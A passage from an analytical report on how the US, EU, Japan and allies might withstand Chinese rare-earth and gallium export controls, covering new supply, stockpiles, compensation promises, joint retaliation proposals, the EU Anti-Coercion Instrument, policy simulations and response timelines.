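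Europe has spent much less. A 2023 EU plan set a target of refining 40 percent of the bloc's strategic materials at home by 2030. The European Court of Auditors concluded in February 2026 that efforts to diversify imports had produced no "tangible results". The European Commission's newer plan, RESourceEU, is supposed to mobilise €3 billion within a year. The chief executive of Solvay, a Belgian chemical company, says the company could refine all 17 rare earths for European customers but would lose money without state support. Teer expects Europe to import almost all its rare-earth ore until at least the mid-2030s.

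The outlook for gallium is better, since the world uses so little of it. Alcoa plans to produce 100 tonnes a year, more than a tenth of world production, in Western Australia with Japanese, American and Australian money, starting in 2026. A Greek plant is due to add 50 tonnes a year by 2028.

For rare earths as a whole, Teer cites two versions of an International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast. In one, new supply meets 50 percent of demand outside China for mined ore by 2035, 25 percent for refined metals and 20 percent for magnets. The other implies 85, 50 and 30 percent. The two versions probably use different definitions of demand or new supply, but in both the shortage gets worse at each step from ore to magnet, so an ally with plenty of Australian ore could still need Chinese magnets.

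The IEA estimates that closing the gap would take $60 billion of public and private investment, and that Europe would lose $1.5 trillion a year if rare earths were completely cut off. That loss is around 7 percent of the EU's output, several times what Bogmans and colleagues calculated for Germany, so the estimate may count everything made with rare earths as lost. But the investment would be worthwhile even if the true loss were a tenth as large and a cut-off were fairly unlikely.

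Stockpiles could help sooner than mines, but governments have to fill them from the same scarce supply. Project Vault, an American stockpile, gives priority to American industry, and Teer warns that such purchases can make shortages worse for everyone else. The EU has only a pilot stockpiling project. The purchase caps in Beijing's general licences also limit how fast anyone can build reserves.

### Who shares the losses

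Compensation could change an ally's decision even if it is never paid. In the earlier invented example, the ally stayed out because joining was worth 4.5 but had an expected cost of 5, from 2 in lost sales plus a 30 percent chance of losing 10 to retaliation. If its partners promised to cover a quarter of the damage from retaliation, the expected cost would fall to 2 + 0.3 × 7.5 = 4.25, and the ally would join. The partners would pay 2.5 only if China retaliated. But the ally has to believe the promise before it joins, and few existing promises are firm enough for that.

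| Promise | Money or obligation attached |
|---|---|
| Japan's agreement with Lynas | Commitment to buy 5,000 tonnes a year at a minimum price until 2038 |
| US agreement with MP Materials | $400 million of equity and a ten-year minimum price |
| RESourceEU | €3 billion that the EU intends to mobilise |
| EU solidarity mechanism | Proposal due in December 2026 |
| Anti-Coercion Instrument | Duty to consult other affected countries, but no duty to compensate anyone |
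| Pax Silica | No known duty to compensate or defend a member |

The EU's solidarity mechanism comes closest to the compensation in the example. According to *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, the Commission had announced that it would help member states facing economic coercion or trade retaliation but had not yet published the terms. Such a fund might compensate a German carmaker that lost its magnet supply to Chinese retaliation for a Dutch export control. It would probably not compensate ASML for machines that the control itself stopped it from selling, so the Netherlands would still bear its largest and most certain loss.

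Governments have also bought goods that China shut out, but these purchases have been mostly symbolic. In early 2022, Taiwan's state liquor company bought 20,400 bottles of Lithuanian rum that had been bound for China. In 2023, the US military began buying Japanese seafood after a Chinese ban. Its first order was just under a tonne of scallops, compared with the more than 100,000 tonnes Japan had sold to mainland China the year before. Private buyers have bought far more, as they did with Australian barley. Such purchases would not help a country that had lost a supply of minerals.

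Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want more secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. It held a summit in Washington in June 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the effort, told Seth that China's mineral controls had put American allies "on alert". The group may help governments find joint projects, which members can finance separately. But a Japanese minister deciding on a servicing ban could not count on Pax Silica to replace lost yttrium or pay for the damage.

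### Collective resilience

Victor Cha, of Georgetown University, thinks that finding new suppliers and customers is too defensive, because it limits the damage from Chinese pressure but doesn't discourage China from applying it. In his 2023 congressional testimony, *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*, he proposed that countries promise to retaliate together if China punishes any one of them, much as NATO members promise to defend each other. They would threaten to withhold goods that China can't easily buy elsewhere. For example, China gets over 90 percent of its imported silver powder, which is used in solar panels, from Japan.

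Cha searched 2022 United Nations trade data for goods where more than 70 percent of China's imports came from the countries it had targeted. The 18 targets sold China 412 such goods, worth almost $47 billion. He suggested starting with the G7 and Australia because small countries might fear being singled out.

| Country | Goods on which China depends for over 70% of imports | Value in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
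| United States | 87 | $11.5 billion |
| Australia | 14 | $10.6 billion |
| Canada | 18 | $5.1 billion |
| Japan | 124 | $5.0 billion |
| France | 27 | $2.5 billion |
| Italy | 55 | $1.2 billion |
| Germany | 64 | $0.8 billion |
| United Kingdom | 6 | $0.5 billion |

These goods made up only about 1.4 percent of China's imports that year. Goods with a low import value can still be important, as rare earths show, but the list also includes whisky, brandy and Kentucky bluegrass seed for football pitches. The data also cover only imports. If China makes most of a product itself, losing 90 percent of its imports of that product might barely matter. Cha acknowledges that Chinese firms could replace some of the goods at a cost. A better list would show how long Chinese factories could run without each item.

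The burden would also be very uneven. If China withheld magnets from Germany and the group responded with a full embargo on these goods, Australian exporters could lose almost 13 times as much revenue as German ones. Australia would have a strong incentive to find an excuse not to join, and Beijing would know this. Cha concedes that some countries would rely on others to retaliate and that companies might refuse to take part. The group also leaves out the Netherlands and South Korea, two of the countries whose support for chip controls matters most.

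Drezner questions whether allies need such a risky scheme, arguing that most of China's targets have made only symbolic concessions and have not changed sides. That fits the trade cases from Norway to Lithuania, but it has little bearing on governments that gave way before China acted. Cha's examples of successful Chinese pressure, such as South Korea's silence on Hong Kong after the THAAD dispute, are weak evidence because Seoul might have kept quiet anyway. His 2026 book draws on more than 600 cases of Chinese pressure, according to Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade*, but more cases do not by themselves show what governments would have done without that pressure.

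### Protected markets and threats over technology

In his two 2026 studies, Teer tries to combine the case for new supply with the case for deterrence. He argues that subsidies for rare earths alone will fail because China could retaliate with batteries, chemicals or older kinds of chips instead, and governments can't afford to subsidise a replacement for everything. He therefore wants governments to pay for new mines and refineries at first, then use tariffs and public purchasing rules to make manufacturers buy from allied producers, which would shift the cost from taxpayers to buyers.

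If a German motor maker had to pay more for allied magnets, a Chinese competitor with cheap magnets could undercut it. Teer would therefore put tariffs on finished motors too, and ideally the United States, Europe and Japan would adopt the same ones. The tariffs would offset the Chinese company's cost advantage, but they would also widen the dispute, since China would lose sales of motors and cars as well as magnets. The allies would also have to trust one another not to offer exemptions. Washington has promised to ban Chinese magnets from its weapons from January 2027, but Teer expects it to keep issuing waivers until enough other magnets are available.

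Until the new supply arrives, Teer would have the allies threaten to restrict China's access to their markets and to chip technology. The obvious threat is to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China, but the allies can make that threat only while the servicing continues. The MATCH Act would ban servicing whatever Beijing did about minerals, which would remove much of this leverage. A government that wanted to deter a magnet embargo might prefer to hold the ban in reserve.

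Teer cites one recent success for counter-threats. In January 2026 President Trump dropped a threat of tariffs on European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland, after the EU had threatened €93 billion of trade measures. Teer thinks the EU's threat probably contributed. But he says that China tolerates economic pain much better than the United States does, which makes the episode a poor guide to how Beijing would react.

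Stronger allied threats could lead to more open conflict. In a review of sanctions research in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, Wolf (2026) finds that countries are less likely to impose sanctions when one side would suffer much more than the other. Either the stronger side gets its way by threatening, or the side that would lose most never tries. When both can do similar damage, each may think the other is bluffing. Better allied deterrence could therefore lead to fewer quiet concessions to Beijing but more embargoes.

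### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU already has a legal procedure for making such threats. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines economic coercion as another country restricting trade or investment, or threatening to, in order to change a legitimate decision by the EU or a member state. The rule covers omissions as well as actions, so it could apply if China left German licence applications unanswered until the Dutch dropped an export control.

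The procedure has several stages:

1. The Commission examines the case, normally for up to four months.
2. The member states decide whether it is coercion, normally within ten weeks.
3. The Commission negotiates with the other country and considers whether to respond, usually for up to six months.
4. If talks fail, the Commission proposes countermeasures, and a committee of member states votes on them.
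5. The measures take effect, normally within three months.

If every stage took its full normal time, the EU would respond about 15 months after starting the process, though it can move faster at each stage. In the second stage, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must agree that coercion has occurred. The committee in the fourth stage needs the same kind of majority to approve a measure, and if it reaches no opinion, the Commission cannot go ahead. Countries afraid of Beijing can therefore block a response by abstaining.

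Possible countermeasures include tariffs, limits on investment and public contracts, and restrictions on exports, including goods already under export control. The EU could use the export restrictions to withhold chipmaking equipment. But the law requires that its response not exceed the injury it has suffered, and Teer's "escalate-to-deescalate" approach would be hard to reconcile with that limit.

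The instrument could work faster if China threatens retaliation first, because the EU can then approve a response that takes effect on the day China carries out the threat. Explicit warnings like those Japan received in 2024 would give the EU time to do this, but a sudden licensing notice like the one in April 2025 would not.

The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* called it "untested" in early 2026. That November, *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) described the obstacle as political, not technical. The GTPO paper, also by Schaupp, supports this with a list of 27 episodes of coercion against EU countries since 2016. No episode directly targeted or especially exposed more than seven member states, and 12 countries do not appear in the list. Any decision to use the instrument would therefore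 have needed votes from at least eight governments with little at stake.

Those governments might still help, since they could be targets next time. But Horn, in *Antitvångsinstrumentet*, points out that a response would hurt some member states more than others, in ways that are hard to predict. Schaupp would let the Commission, rather than member states, decide whether coercion has occurred. Member states would still have to vote on the response, which is the more difficult vote.

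A case about chip controls would not be easy to prove under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, because China justifies its mineral export licences on national security grounds and the regulation requires the EU to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern. Dutch officials would need evidence that Beijing had tied the licences to a decision about ASML.

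Coercion could be easier to prove in the case of the MATCH Act, because the bill openly states its demands on allied governments. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument applies to any non-EU country, and Europeans first discussed it after American tariffs and sanctions threats during Trump's first term. In *US Coercion and EU Responses*, Schild considers using it against more recent demands by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Washington would answer that it was protecting international security, and member states that rely on American troops might not vote against the United States. Still, a dispute over the bill could lead the EU to use the instrument, its main defence against Chinese pressure, against the United States first.

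The Commission is preparing another tool, which trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič was due to present on 9 December 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026). It is expected to let the EU restrict imports before finishing an investigation. In November, Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026) reported that China had already threatened to respond. Through negotiation, the EU also secured a promise from China in October of more predictable rare-earth licences. The EU was preparing new trade measures at the time, but China also wanted to keep selling cars in Europe, so it is unclear how much the pressure from those measures helped.

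### Exercises with role-players

Nobody has tried joint deterrence against China, so some researchers have simulated economic conflict instead. For the MIT Security Studies Program's *2023 US-China Economic Conflict Simulation*, thirty experts, including economists, business leaders and former officials, spent two days playing nearly a dozen countries in a crisis over Taiwan. According to Lawfare's *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China*, the conflict escalated quickly and in unexpected directions. American allies suffered too, but China's economy ended up substantially worse off than America's.

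FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which 20 people, mostly senior Taiwanese finance experts, played policymakers in Taiwan, the United States and China. In one scenario, China gradually increased pressure to wear Taiwan down. The other combined cyberattacks with supply chain disruptions over weeks and months. The Washington Times (2026) described an exercise in Seoul in which 50 diplomats, officials, businesspeople and others simulated Chinese and Russian pressure on Taiwan and Europe. Economic and political strains on the allies emerged very quickly.

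These exercises can reveal gaps in a plan, such as two governments counting on the same stockpile, but they can't measure p. Taiwanese bankers playing Chinese leaders may be tougher or more cautious than the real ones, and players do not lose their jobs when a factory closes. Each run also produces only one of many possible outcomes. All three exercises concerned Taiwan or a wider confrontation, where the stakes are much higher than in a dispute over servicing ASML's machines.

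### Whether help can arrive in time

A cut-off starts to hurt long before most of these protections could work.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Honda stops a factory after China's ban on Nexperia chips | 24 days |
| Western firms use up their rare-earth stocks | 2 to 6 months |
| EU countermeasures take effect, at the normal limits | About 15 months |
| Lynas delivers heavy rare earths after the 2023 investment | About 2.5 years |
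| A new Greek gallium plant reaches full output | About 3 years |
| The EU opens its own rare-earth mines | Mid-2030s or later |

Lynas was fairly quick because it already had a mine and a refinery. A new company would probably take longer. During the first few months, an ally can rely only on stocks, emergency help from partners and threats prepared in advance. China's licences limit the stocks, and neither the emergency help nor the threats have yet been tested against a Chinese embargo.

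An ally has some control over the timing, because it decides when to announce a new restriction. Japan could, for instance, wait to ban servicing until Lynas is producing yttrium, which would make one likely form of retaliation much less harmful. But Chinese factories would keep their Japanese machines running in the meantime, and Chinese toolmakers would have more time to copy them.
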